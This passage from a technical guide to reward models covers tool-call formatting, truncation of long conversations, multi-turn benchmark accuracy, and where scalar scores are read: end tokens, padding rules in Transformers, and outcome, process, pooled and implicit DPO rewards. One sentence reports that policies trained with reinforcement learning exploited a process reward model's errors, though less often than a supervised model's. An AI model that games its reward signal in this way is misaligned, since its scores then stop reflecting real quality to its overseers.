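There is little evidence on whether reward models score more accurately with or without an agent's thoughts. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, gave reward models the full record of an agent's work, including its thoughts, but did not repeat the test without them. The rubrics behind their labels, however, assess only behaviour visible to the user.

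### Tool calls and results

A model uses a tool, such as a search engine or a database, by writing a call with the tool's name and arguments. The software runs the tool and adds the result as a new message. To judge a call, the reward model also needs the tool's definition, which lists its parameters. According to TRL's documentation, calls and results should go in the message list and definitions in a separate `tools` column.

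*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) trained scalar reward models for tool calls and published their input format. The system message contains the tool definitions in JSON and an instruction to assess the calls. The user's question follows, and the assistant message contains the call, also in JSON. In the paper's example, the user describes a person who is 5 feet 10 inches tall, and the call gives the height as 68. The definition specifies inches, so the correct value is 70. Without the definition, the input wouldn't show which unit the tool expects.

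The same tool call can produce different tokens if the JSON has different spacing or key order. Templates also differ in the form of arguments they accept. DeepSeek-V3's original template, for example, requires text and crashes when it receives a structured object. Format differences are a particular risk in tool data because correct calls often come from a curated dataset and incorrect ones from models, as they did for Agarwal and colleagues. Parsing every valid call and writing it out again with one function removes these differences.

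A tool-using conversation can contain many assistant messages between two user messages, so developers again have to choose what to compare. A different project with the same name, *ToolRM* (2025), cuts each conversation at every assistant message and evaluates that message given the ones before it. Wang and colleagues compare whole trajectories, meaning all of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results for a task. A trajectory's score therefore also depends on text the agent didn't write, such as an error message from a tool.

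### When old turns don't fit

Reward models often train on short sequences. By default, TRL's reward trainer discards any pair in which either conversation exceeds 1,024 tokens, and Li and colleagues set their limit at 2,048. In Wang and colleagues' tool-use benchmark, the average trajectory exceeds 1,024 tokens in every category and reaches about 6,500 in the hardest. TRL's default limit would exclude conversations of that length from training.

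At scoring time, the software may shorten a long conversation instead of discarding it. Cutting from the right removes the end of the response (covered in the next section). Cutting from the left first removes the start marker, the system message and the tool definitions, and the sequence may then begin in the middle of a message. The software can preserve the format by dropping whole exchanges, oldest first, and keeping the system message and tool definitions.

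The reward model still loses information when earlier turns are cut. Without the turn that mentions the nut allergy, almond cake may score higher than the other dessert. In training, the same cut leaves a label that nothing in the remaining text explains. Cutting tool results causes a similar problem. Wang and colleagues give their lowest rating to an agent that attributes facts to a tool whose output doesn't contain them. Without that output, the reward model may not be able to distinguish an accurate report from an invented one.

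Shortening can also give two candidates different histories. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, a 200-token response leaves room for 3,896 tokens of history, and a 1,200-token response leaves room for only 2,896. Because the prompts then differ, the prompt offset no longer cancels. It is better to cut the history at the same point for all responses to a prompt, leaving room for the longest, and to keep each tool call with its result.

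### Accuracy on multi-turn benchmarks

*AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of how well reward models judge the final response in a long conversation. It uses existing preference datasets in which two responses follow the same history, and keeps only conversations with at least four user messages. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of three scalar reward models on all of these conversations and on those with at least seven user messages.

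| Dataset | Skywork 8B (4+ / 7+) | QRM 27B (4+ / 7+) | INF-ORM 70B (4+ / 7+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback | 78.7 / 78.8 | 72.3 / 72.6 | 84.1 / 84.3 |
| Nectar | 72.1 / 70.7 | 75.0 / 74.9 | 77.7 / 77.6 |
| Anthropic helpful, training split | 65.8 / 65.7 | 64.8 / 63.3 | 67.4 / 66.1 |

Accuracy on the longer conversations is never more than 1.5 points below accuracy on the larger set. The larger set includes the longer conversations, which makes the two figures more alike, but accuracy shows no sign of collapsing. The choice of dataset affects accuracy much more than the number of turns does.

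Whole tool-use trajectories are harder to score. Wang and colleagues assembled 1,171 pairs covering planning, recovery from tool errors, refusal of unsafe requests and cases where no tool is suitable. Language models assigned the labels. Two human annotators audited 291 pairs and mostly agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.71 to 0.86. INF-ORM 70B was the most accurate of six scalar reward models, averaging 69.2 percent, close to the 70.0 percent of the best general language model used as a judge. The 8B Skywork-V2 models scored about 66 percent.

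The scalar models were weakest on safety refusals, with 49 to 59 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. That category has only 51 pairs, so each figure is uncertain by about 14 points. Its rejected trajectories are also nearly twice as long as the chosen ones on average, which would lower the accuracy of any model that favours longer trajectories.

Wang and colleagues also report accuracy by number of turns, averaged over each type of evaluator:

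| Turns | Scalar reward models | Language models as judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 56.8 | 60.2 |
| 6–15 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| 16–20 | 64.8 | 71.8 |
| 21–30 | 57.8 | 64.2 |
| 31 or more | 52.0 | 65.8 |

Scalar models score barely above chance on the longest trajectories, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of length because its rows also differ in the kind of task. Pairs where no tool is suitable average 2.2 turns, and hard multi-turn planning pairs average 20.9.

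A reward model with modest accuracy can still help choose among trajectories. Wang and colleagues used evaluators to pick the best of four trajectories on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. Selection with a Skywork-V2 model raised the agent's score from 48.7 to 52.1, compared with 49.3 for random choice and 61.5 for perfect choice.

A reward model that improves single tool calls may not improve multi-turn conversations. Agarwal and colleagues used their 14B reward model to pick the best of 32 outputs on an earlier version of that leaderboard, which raised single-turn accuracy for all nine generating models. Multi-turn accuracy rose for the five Qwen3 models but fell for the four xLAM-2 models, which specialise in tool use. The largest drop was from 67.0 to 61.6 percent. Half of the reward model's training data was multi-turn or close to it, so a lack of such data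 is unlikely to explain the drop.

Evidence on much longer inputs comes mainly from generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of using a scalar head. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026) found that most of these models stayed above 50 percent accuracy up to 64,000 tokens, but the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct fell sharply at 64,000 and 128,000. Scalar models may not have the same limits.

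None of these benchmarks separates the difficulty of the conversations from the way the software renders them. This matters for QRM 27B, which scored between 63 and 75 percent on ordinary long chats but only 52.8 percent on Wang and colleagues' trajectories. The model may be bad at judging tool use, but excessive length or unfamiliar formatting could also explain the low score, because its base model, Gemma 2, has a context window of 8,192 tokens and a template without system or tool roles. Scoring the same trajectories in several formats, with the content fixed, would help to tell these explanations apart.

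## Reading the score at the final token

The scalar head normally reads the hidden state at the final non-padding token, because with causal attention no earlier position can reflect the whole response.

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. One response is "Yes, you can take both." and the other is "Yes, you can take both, but never on the same day." The responses have the same tokens through the word "both", so their hidden states and scores at that word are identical, however the model is trained. The hidden state at the end of each response can reflect whether the warning is there.

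The choice of position also determines which of the head's outputs are meaningful scores. The Bradley-Terry loss uses one score per conversation, so training fits the head only to hidden states at the chosen position. Earlier positions still affect that score, because the final token gathers information from them through attention, and gradients flow back to them along the same path. But the loss doesn't train the head to produce meaningful scores at those earlier positions.

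### A special token at the end

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether a fixed token at the end works better than whatever ordinary token the text ends with. They trained reward models, which they call preference models, on plain text with labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:". They then added a special "end-of-context" token to the end of every sequence and read the score there. They used the token that normally marks the start of a sequence, though they note that many others would work in principle.

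They compared models trained and tested with the token to models trained and tested without it. Some of the models also had an extra stage of training on millions of public comparisons, such as pairs of Stack Exchange answers with different numbers of votes. The token helped on every dataset they tried, with and without this extra stage. They describe the improvement as clear but don't state its size. Since each model used the same format in training and testing, a format mismatch can't explain the gain.

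Askell and colleagues propose two reasons why an end token helps. First, a word or two at the end of a statement can change or reverse its meaning, so it is useful to mark where the text stops. Second, a model without the token has to infer where the text stops. With causal attention, the hidden state at a full stop is the same whether the response ends there or continues for three more paragraphs, so the model has to prepare a usable score at every token that might be the last. An end token appears only once and marks the end unambiguously.

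They did not test these explanations separately, and their set-up suggests another. Their fine-tuning normally included a next-token loss with the same weight as the preference loss. An ordinary token's hidden state then has to support both next-token prediction and a score, while the end token's hidden state only has to support the score. A standard reward model has no next-token loss, so it might gain less from the extra token.

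Most chat templates close the last message with an end marker, so a reward model trained on their output usually gets this benefit without extra work. The result matters more for plain-text formats and for software that omits the marker by mistake.

### What the head outputs before the end marker

Huang and colleagues add an end-of-text marker to every summary and read the score only at that marker. They also looked at what the head outputs at the other positions. One of their examples is a summary by a 1-billion-parameter policy, scored by a reward model of the same size. At its first six tokens the outputs lie between −7.04 and −4.47, and at its last five they rise:

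| Token | `leave` | `me` | `alone` | `?` | end-of-text marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Huang and colleagues found that the outputs before the marker were almost always negative for all the policies and reward models they examined. They treat only the value at the marker as valid.

The negative sign means little, because the loss doesn't fix where zero falls on the score scale. The differences between positions are more informative. Reading this summary's score at `alone`, two positions early, would lower it by 2.48 points, or about one and a half times the standard deviation of the 1B reward models' scores on the validation data (about 1.66). Reading it at the question mark would lower it by only 0.41 points, which a developer could easily overlook. These figures come from a single summary, so they don't show how large such errors usually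 are.

The reward can also be read at other special tokens. Huang and colleagues cite a remark by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the company's newer systems read the reward at a token reserved for that purpose.

### Finding the position in a padded batch

A padded batch has one row per conversation. A second array of the same shape, the attention mask, has a 1 for every real token and a 0 for every padding token. The final token is the last real token in each row.

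Positions start at 0, as in code. The table shows a six-token sequence in a batch eight positions wide, with the question omitted for brevity and the final token in bold.

| Padding | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | start marker | `It` | `␣is` | `␣blue` | `.` | **end marker** | padding | padding |
| Left | padding | padding | start marker | `It` | `␣is` | `␣blue` | `.` | **end marker** |
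| Both sides | padding | start marker | `It` | `␣is` | `␣blue` | `.` | **end marker** | padding |

Reinforcement learning code often pads sequences on both sides. It pads the prompts on the left so that every response starts in the same column, and it pads the responses on the right because they end in different columns.

Lambert's example code finds the position from the attention mask. It adds up the mask, which gives the number of real tokens, and subtracts 1. Huang and colleagues look for the first padding token and step back one position, or take the last position if the row has no padding. A third rule takes the rightmost token that differs from the padding token. For the three rows above, the rules give these positions:

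| Rule | Right padding | Left padding | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the attention mask, minus 1 | 5, end marker | 5, `␣blue` | 5, `.` |
| First padding token, minus 1 | 5, end marker | −1, end marker | −1, padding |
| Last token that is not padding | 5, end marker | 7, end marker | 6, end marker |

All three rules are correct with right padding. The sum of the mask gives the wrong position whenever there is padding on the left, because it counts the real tokens but not the padding before them. The second rule gives −1 if the row begins with padding. In Python, index −1 is the last position, which is correct if all the padding is on the left but holds a padding token if there is padding on both sides. A program can avoid this by starting its search for padding at the first token of the response.

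A safer way to use the mask is to take the last position where it is 1. This gives the correct answers, 5, 7 and 6. Unlike the rule based on the last non-padding token, this method doesn't depend on the padding token being different from every real token.

### The rule in Transformers

As of May 2026, the Transformers library took the score from the last token that is not padding. Its shared class for sequence classification (Hugging Face, 2025) applies the scalar head at every position, then returns the score at the rightmost position whose token ID differs from the padding ID in the model's configuration. The class passes the attention mask to the backbone but doesn't use it to choose the position.

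This rule dates from early 2025. Before then, the Llama class and many others found the first padding token and used the token before it. *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, 2025) corrected the Gemma class first, then extended the change to the library's other classification models. A reviewer approved it on 30 January 2025.

The change missed at least one model. In *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`* (June 2026), Sun found that the BioGPT class still counted the non-padding tokens and subtracted 1. With left padding, this made it read an earlier token and return wrong scores without any error. Sun describes it as the last decoder class in the library with the old rule. Models that load their own code from a checkpoint can still use any rule, so upgrading the library doesn't necessarily fix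 them.

The current rule depends on the padding token ID in the model's configuration, which is set separately from the tokenizer's. If that ID is missing, the class raises an error for any batch larger than one. If it is set but doesn't match the tokenizer's, the class raises no error. It treats the padding as real text and reads every score at the last column of the batch. Only the longest conversation is then scored at the right token. The other scores come from padding positions and can change with the length of the longest conversation in the batch.

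A similar problem arises if a program passes embedding vectors to the model instead of token numbers. The class can't detect padding in vectors, so it logs a warning and uses the last column.

### When padding and the end marker are the same token

Many language models come without a padding token, so developers often use the end-of-sequence token for padding as well. TRL's documentation says that its reward trainer does this by default if the tokenizer has no padding token. The example code in EasyDeL's *Reward Model Training*, a guide for another training library, does the same for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In that model's tokenizer, the end-of-sequence token is the end-of-turn marker, which closes every message in the conversation.

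Take the question about the color of the sky and the answer "It is blue." in Llama 3's format. The sequence has 21 tokens, with end-of-turn markers at index 11, after the question, and at index 20, after the answer. If a program pads it to 24 tokens with that same marker, the rules give different positions:

| Rule | Index | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Last position where the tokenizer's mask is 1 | 20 | end-of-turn marker |
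| First padding token, minus 1 | 10 | `?` |
| Last token that is not padding | 19 | `.` |

The second rule incorrectly counts the marker after the question as padding, so it reads the score at the question mark. The chosen and rejected conversations are identical up to that point, so they get the same score, and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$, as for any two equal scores.

The loss also stays there. For model weights $\theta$, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is

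$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = -(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial r_{\text{chosen}}}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial r_{\text{rejected}}}{\partial \theta}\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability given to the annotator's choice. Both scores come from the same tokens and the same weights, so the two derivatives are equal and the gradient is zero. Rounding can leave a tiny remainder, which an Adam-type optimiser may scale up into random drift, but the model learns nothing about the responses.

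A loss near 0.69 is normal for an untrained model, so the other logged values are more helpful. TRL logs accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, and margin as the average difference between the two scores. An untrained model that reads the right position usually has an accuracy near 50 percent, because its scores differ at random. If the program reads both scores inside the shared prompt, accuracy and margin are both at or very near zero.

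The optional penalty that centres scores around zero can hide the problem. If both scores start at 1.0 and the coefficient is 0.01, the penalty is $0.01 \times (1+1)^2 = 0.04$, so the total loss starts at 0.733. As training pulls the shared score towards zero, the loss falls to 0.693, which could look like slow progress.

A fixed system message makes the error worse. The first end-of-turn marker then comes after that message, so the program reads the score at a point before the user's first message, and every conversation in the dataset gets the same score.

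The rule in current Transformers code fails less visibly. It skips all the padding but also the real end marker, because both have the same token ID. In this example it reads the score at the full stop. Training still works and the loss falls as usual, because the full stop comes after the rest of the answer. But the model then works like the design without an end token, which did worse in Askell and colleagues' experiments. It also gives "It is blue." the same score with or without an end marker, so it can't distinguish a finished response from one that a length limit cut off at the same point.

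This can happen with default settings. If a developer trains Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with TRL on chat data and never sets a padding token, the end-of-turn marker would also serve as padding, and the model would read the score one token early. If another program later uses the attention mask to find the position, it reads the score at the end-of-turn marker, where the head was not trained.

The tokenizer's attention mask identifies the final real token because it marks the padding that the tokenizer added. Some programs instead build a new mask by comparing each token with the padding ID. If the end marker has the same ID, the new mask can't distinguish real end markers from padding, and so hides every end marker inside the conversation from the backbone's attention.

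Qwen2's template avoids this problem because it ends a finished conversation with the end marker and a newline. Even if the program pads with the end marker, the newline is the last token that differs from the padding, so the current rule finds the true final position. Qwen's chat models also normally pad with the end-of-text marker, not the marker that closes messages. But the ambiguity returns if a developer appends the end-of-text marker to each conversation or trains a Qwen3 base model on plain text that ends with it. *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* describes a related error in the Transformers text-generation code. A check for right padding looked at whether the last token was the padding token and raised false alarms for Qwen3, whose padding token has a second use. The fix checks the attention mask where one is available.

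Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token for a different reason. Supervised fine-tuning usually ignores padding when it computes the loss. If padding and the end marker are the same token, it ignores the end markers too, and the policy may never learn to stop. A separate token helps both the policy and the reward model. Llama 3.1's vocabulary already has an entry meant for padding. For a model without one, the developer can add an entry, enlarge the embedding matrix, and set the same padding token ID in the tokenizer and the model's configuration. The new embedding row needs no training as long as the mask hides the padding and the program never reads a score at a padding position.

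### Left and right padding

With right padding, causal attention keeps the padding from affecting the score, because every real token comes before the padding and can't attend to it. With left padding, the padding comes first, and only the attention mask prevents the real tokens from attending to it. A program that omits the mask may therefore give correct scores with right padding and wrong ones with left padding.

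The padding side can also affect position numbers. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position, so if a program counts two padding tokens on the left as positions 0 and 1, the first real token gets the vector for position 2. The program has to number the real tokens from 0 instead. Most newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use rotary position embeddings, where attention depends on the distance between tokens. Shifting the whole sequence by two positions doesn't change those distances, so in exact arithmetic the score stays the same.

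Rounding still causes small differences. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on sequences right-padded to 638 tokens, but their PPO code left-pads prompts to 512 tokens and then adds 53 response tokens. For the 6.9B reward model, scores under the two methods differed by an average of −0.0005 points, which they call negligible. That average includes both positive and negative differences, so individual scores may have differed by more. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* also linked small discrepancies to rotary embeddings, and found that higher numerical precision reduced but did not eliminate them.

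In the ArmoRM forum thread *batched predictions with padding through the model don't seem to work correctly*, a user found that a conversation got different results alone and in a padded batch. The user first suspected the code that picks which token position to score, then decided that this code was mostly right and that the Llama backbone returned different values even with a correct mask. No one in the thread established the cause. A quick way to detect the problem is to score the same conversation without padding, with padding on the right, and with padding on the left. Differences of thousandths of a point are likely due to rounding, but differences of whole points probably mean that the program is reading the wrong position or using the wrong mask.

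### Conversations cut on the right

Tokenizers usually shorten a long sequence by removing tokens from the right, so they remove the end marker first. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, a conversation of 1,025 tokens loses only its end marker if the marker comes last. A conversation of 1,100 tokens loses its last 76 tokens, and the program reads the score at whatever word or word piece is now at index 1,023. None of the position rules can fix this, because the end marker they should find is no longer in the sequence.

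Truncating conversations to 1,024 tokens during training can teach the model to give higher scores to sequences without an end marker. If the chosen conversation has 1,100 tokens and the rejected one has 900, only the rejected one keeps its end marker. If annotators tend to prefer longer responses, the model can lower its loss by learning this pattern, and it may then overrate responses that stop mid-sentence. If the shared history alone fills all 1,024 positions, truncation removes both responses. The two sequences are then identical, so the pair has a loss of 0.693 and no gradient, just as if the program had read the score inside the prompt.

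TRL avoids these errors by discarding any pair with a conversation over the limit. The drawback is that the model trains on fewer long responses. A developer can raise the limit if memory allows, or set it to `None` to turn the filter off.

Huang and colleagues shorten the prompt instead. If a Reddit post and its labels exceed 512 tokens, their code removes the last paragraph of the post, not just the tokens over the limit. In one case this reduced the prompt from 519 tokens to 449. They add the summary and its end marker afterwards, so neither is cut.

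If the response itself is too long, shortening the prompt doesn't help. It is usually better to drop the pair from training, and to return an error when scoring. A program could instead cut the response and add an end marker. The score would still be read at an end marker, but it would be for a text that stops abruptly, while the annotator judged the full response.

A response cut off at the policy's own length limit also lacks an end marker. Huang and colleagues call the reward for such a response undefined, because the reward model was trained to score only at the marker. Policy training therefore often uses a fixed penalty in place of the reward model's score.

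Searching for the last end marker doesn't solve this. In Llama 3's format, an unfinished answer has no end marker, so the search finds the one at the end of the user's message. Every unfinished answer to that prompt then gets the same score, because the score is read before the answer begins.

### The newline after Qwen's end marker

Qwen2's template, unlike Llama 3's, puts a newline after the end marker, so the score can be read at either token. In the 31-token version of the sky example, the end marker is at index 29 and the newline is at index 30. Both come after the whole answer, and the newline adds no information about quality because every finished conversation ends with the same two tokens. Either position can work if training and scoring use the same one.

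The rule in Transformers selects the newline when the text comes straight from the template. Yuan and colleagues apply their scalar head to the last non-padding token of Qwen3 models, so they would also read the score at the newline if they used Qwen3's template unchanged. If a program strips trailing whitespace first, the same rule selects the end marker, so two set-ups with the same model code can read the score at different tokens.

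Policy training is a likely place for such a difference. A Qwen policy stops generating after its end marker, so it doesn't write the newline that follows the marker in the chat template. The sequence ends with the marker if the program sends the policy's tokens directly to the reward model, but with the newline if the program converts the response back to text and reapplies the template. If the reward model was trained on the template's full output, a program that sends the tokens directly has to add the newline first.

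A developer training a new reward model for this purpose could remove the newline from the training sequences and read the score at the end marker, so that the sequences end the same way as the policy's outputs. For an existing reward model, the safest choice is the ending its training code used.

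## Scores read at other positions

Nikulkov found that a standard reward model's outputs mean little before the final token. In held-out Skywork pairs, a model built on Qwen3 4B scored the chosen response higher 50.4 percent of the time halfway through the responses and 90.3 percent of the time at the final token. A model trained to score partial responses reached 78.1 percent at the halfway point, so the first halves do contain useful evidence.

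Ranking finished responses doesn't require useful intermediate scores, but they matter when a developer wants to find where an answer went wrong, abandon a bad response early, or reward a policy for parts of a response. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, used an ordinary reward model to reward a policy for each sentence, based on the change in the model's score from the sentence's start to its end. A policy trained with their own sentence-level reward model beat this policy 76.5 percent of the time, the untrained starting policy 79.1 percent of the time, and a policy trained on ordinary final scores 58.5 percent of the time. Training on an ordinary model's mid-response scores therefore improved the policy much less than training on its final scores.

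### A correctness prediction at every token

The oldest alternative is to train the head at every token of the response. Cobbe and colleagues did this in 2021 for verifiers that judged solutions to school mathematics problems. According to Lambert, they considered having the verifier make one prediction per solution, but by default it made one after each token, as an extra signal to encourage the model to judge the reasoning along the way. Such models later became known as outcome reward models.

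The label $z$ is 1 if the solution's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Every token of the solution gets the same label, and the loss ignores the prompt. With $r_t$ as the head's output at token $t$ and $p_t = \sigma(r_t)$, the loss for a solution of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z\log p_t + (1-z)\log(1-p_t)\Big).$$

The output at each token estimates the probability that the solution will end correctly. Every token of a wrong solution is labeled wrong, even if most of them are fine, but many solutions share an opening, so the model learns how often that opening leads to a correct ending. If 8 of 10 training solutions with the same opening end correctly, the loss at that point is lowest for $p_t = 0.8$. A faulty argument that reaches the right number gets the label 1 at every token, so these labels don't teach the model to find errors in reasoning.

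Training on correctness labels removes the arbitrary offset that preference pairs leave in each prompt's scores. An output of 0 means a 50 percent chance of a correct answer for any prompt. Training also needs no pairs, but someone or something must be able to check the answer. Training an ordinary reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions leaves the offset arbitrary. Lambert points out that the result is still a Bradley-Terry model, although some papers call it an outcome reward model.

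To rank solutions, the software has to combine the per-token outputs. One later version averages the raw outputs and then applies the logistic function. Outputs of 6 and −2 average 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Converting each output to a probability first gives 0.998 and 0.119, which average 0.56. A scoring program should apply these steps in the same order as the training code.

### A label for every step

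A process reward model predicts whether each step of a solution is correct. It normally needs a label for every step, which makes its training data expensive. The score comes from the end of each step, often at a separator such as a double newline. Lambert's example code gives the head three outputs, for incorrect, neutral and correct steps, and computes the loss only at those positions. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues instead insert a special token with a trainable embedding after each step and read the hidden state there.

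Their training objective uses only the position of the first error, because it becomes unclear what counts as correct after a mistake. If $c_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ is correct given everything before it, the probability that the first error is at step $j$ is

$$P(j) = (1-c_j)\prod_{t<j} c_t.$$

For three steps with $c_t$ of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the probabilities of a first error at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.50, and the probability of no error is 0.22. Supervised training maximizes the probability of the annotated position.

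Some papers use the name "process reward model" for a model that predicts the chance that a partial solution will eventually reach the right answer, rather than whether each step is correct. Developers can estimate this chance without human labels by sampling many continuations from each step and counting how many succeed. A valid but pointless step may lower the chance of success, and a wrong step may barely affect it if the generating model usually corrects its mistakes.

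ProcessBench tests whether models can find the first error in mathematical solutions. Its main metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that never reports an error scores zero. In Nikulkov's compilation, open models trained on step labels average between 26.6 and 78.3. Two of them, both 7B models from the Qwen2.5-Math family, score 56.5 and 73.5, so step supervision alone doesn't determine the result.

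Gadetsky and colleagues train a process reward model without any labels. They write a plus or minus sign after each step and use a language model's probabilities for those signs to measure how plausible an error position is. They then train the reward model to find plausible positions. Judging several solutions together makes the probabilities more reliable, but the combined score can be misleadingly high when all the solutions have the same error position, so the method needs a correction. The trained model was up to 15 points more accurate than the same language model used directly as a judge. When it supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, policies exploited its errors less often than a supervised model's, though the problem remained.

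### Pooling over positions

Pooling keeps one score per response but computes it from many hidden states. Mean pooling averages the hidden states, while attention pooling uses learned weights:

$$h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad h_{\text{att}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta_t h_t, \quad \beta_t = \frac{e^{a \cdot h_t}}{\sum_j e^{a \cdot h_j}}.$$

Here $a$ is a trained vector, and a bias would cancel between the top and bottom of the fraction. With a linear head, scoring the mean hidden state is the same as averaging the scores at all positions, because $w \cdot h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t w \cdot h_t$. The preference labels then constrain only the average, so they don't make any individual score meaningful.

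*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) compared pooling methods on LLaMA 7B. The last text token worked best, and max pooling, which takes the largest value in each dimension, worked worst. An added end-of-sequence token did clearly worse than the last text token, the opposite of what Askell and colleagues found. One reason the paper suggests is that LLaMA's pretraining didn't include such a token. That fits the concern about untrained markers, but the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

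In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) ran a newer comparison with instruction-tuned Phi-3.5-mini and two Qwen3 models, each trained on about 40,500 preference pairs. The last-token and mean-pooling versions used the same multilayer head. The AdaJudge version added two or three transformer blocks and a router that weighted last-token, mean and attention scores differently for each input. The table gives accuracy in percent.

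| Starting model | Test | Last token | Mean pooling | AdaJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | RM-Bench | 58.0 | 54.7 | 59.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | RM-Bench, hard part | 34.7 | 29.4 | 21.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | 55.1 | 55.7 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | RM-Bench | 67.6 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | RM-Bench, hard part | 35.0 | 41.4 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | JudgeBench | 62.3 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | RM-Bench | 67.3 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
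| Qwen3 8B | RM-Bench, hard part | 34.8 | 43.6 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | JudgeBench | 63.1 | 63.4 | 66.0 |

Mean pooling is clearly better for both Qwen models on the hard part of RM-Bench, where misleading style makes the better response difficult to recognise. For Phi, mean pooling does worse, and AdaJudge does worse still. In the ablation by Miao and colleagues, with the extra transformer blocks in place, the last-token version scored higher on safety (84.7 compared with 77.0) and mean pooling scored higher on mathematics (68.0 compared with 65.0). These results don't support a fixed rule, and they run opposite to the paper's argument that the last token suits mathematics, where the evidence may be in the final answer, and that mean pooling suits safety, where it may be spread out.

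The router alone didn't help much either. On Qwen3 4B without the extra blocks, it scored 69.8 on RM-Bench and 62.6 on JudgeBench, compared with 69.4 and 64.0 for ordinary mean pooling. The gain seems to require both additions, which make the model slower and harder to serve with standard software.

The last token of a response can also summarize it when more text follows. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) puts several responses to a prompt into one sequence and reads a score at the last token of each, so the model processes the prompt only once. With causal attention, however, each response can attend to earlier responses but not later ones, so their order may affect the scores.

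### Dividing the score among sentences

Qiu and colleagues' sentence-level model trains on ordinary preference pairs but combines scores from the end of every sentence. If $r_i$ is the output after sentence $i$ and $r_0$ the output after the prompt, the response's score is

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\,(r_i - r_{i-1}),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ come from a learned attention calculation. The weights have to differ for the method to do anything new. With a shared weight $\alpha$, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\alpha(r_n - r_0)$. The term $r_0$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the loss, and the result is a final-token reward model again.

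The sentence-level model was trained from Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses. It was 2.7 points more accurate on RewardBench than a final-token model. The improvement in policies is less certain, because the win rate of the policy trained with it against the final-score policy on the AlpacaEval benchmark falls to 51.4 percent after correcting for response length. The method also needs a separate model to find the sentence boundaries.

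*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method that needs no retraining. It divides the final score among tokens in proportion to the final position's attention weight on each. The shares are all positive, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score. Attention weights show which tokens the model used, but not whether those tokens helped or harmed the response.

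### Scores from token probabilities

A language model can also score a response through its existing output layer. The program asks whether the response is good and takes the probability of the token `Yes`. If it compares only `Yes` and `No`, the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})} = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h,$$

where $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the two tokens' rows in the output layer and $h$ is the hidden state where the answer would start. This is still a linear head read at one position, but its weights come from language-model training instead of a random draw. It can therefore give usable scores before any preference training, although the wording and template of the question affect them.

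The implicit reward of a preference-tuned policy uses the probabilities of the response's own tokens. DPO, the method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to

$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\rho(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the tuned policy, $\rho$ is the model it started from, and $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. This is the reward formula from the section on starting checkpoints, without its prompt offset. With $\beta = 0.05$, a token adds 0.035 to the score if the policy gives it a probability of 0.4 and the original model gives it 0.2. The sum gives every partial response a score without a new head, but scoring usually requires running two language models.

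### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same checkpoints, with the same data and loss. They conclude that implicit rewards depend more on the exact tokens in a response, and less on its meaning, than ordinary rewards do.

A one-token response shows why. In the difference between two implicit rewards, the sum that normalises the probabilities cancels:

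$$r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) = \beta\,(u_{\text{chosen}} - u_{\text{rejected}}) \cdot h + \text{constant}.$$

The constant comes from the original model. Suppose training updates only the output layer, on data where `Yes` is preferred to `No`. The gradient changes only the rows for those two tokens. A test pair of `Sure` and `Nope` uses two other rows, which stay unchanged, so the responses remain tied however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy on such unseen tokens stays at 50 percent.

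An ordinary scalar head has one weight vector for all responses and reads the hidden state after the response token. One update changes the score of a new response in proportion to

$$h_{\text{new}} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}).$$

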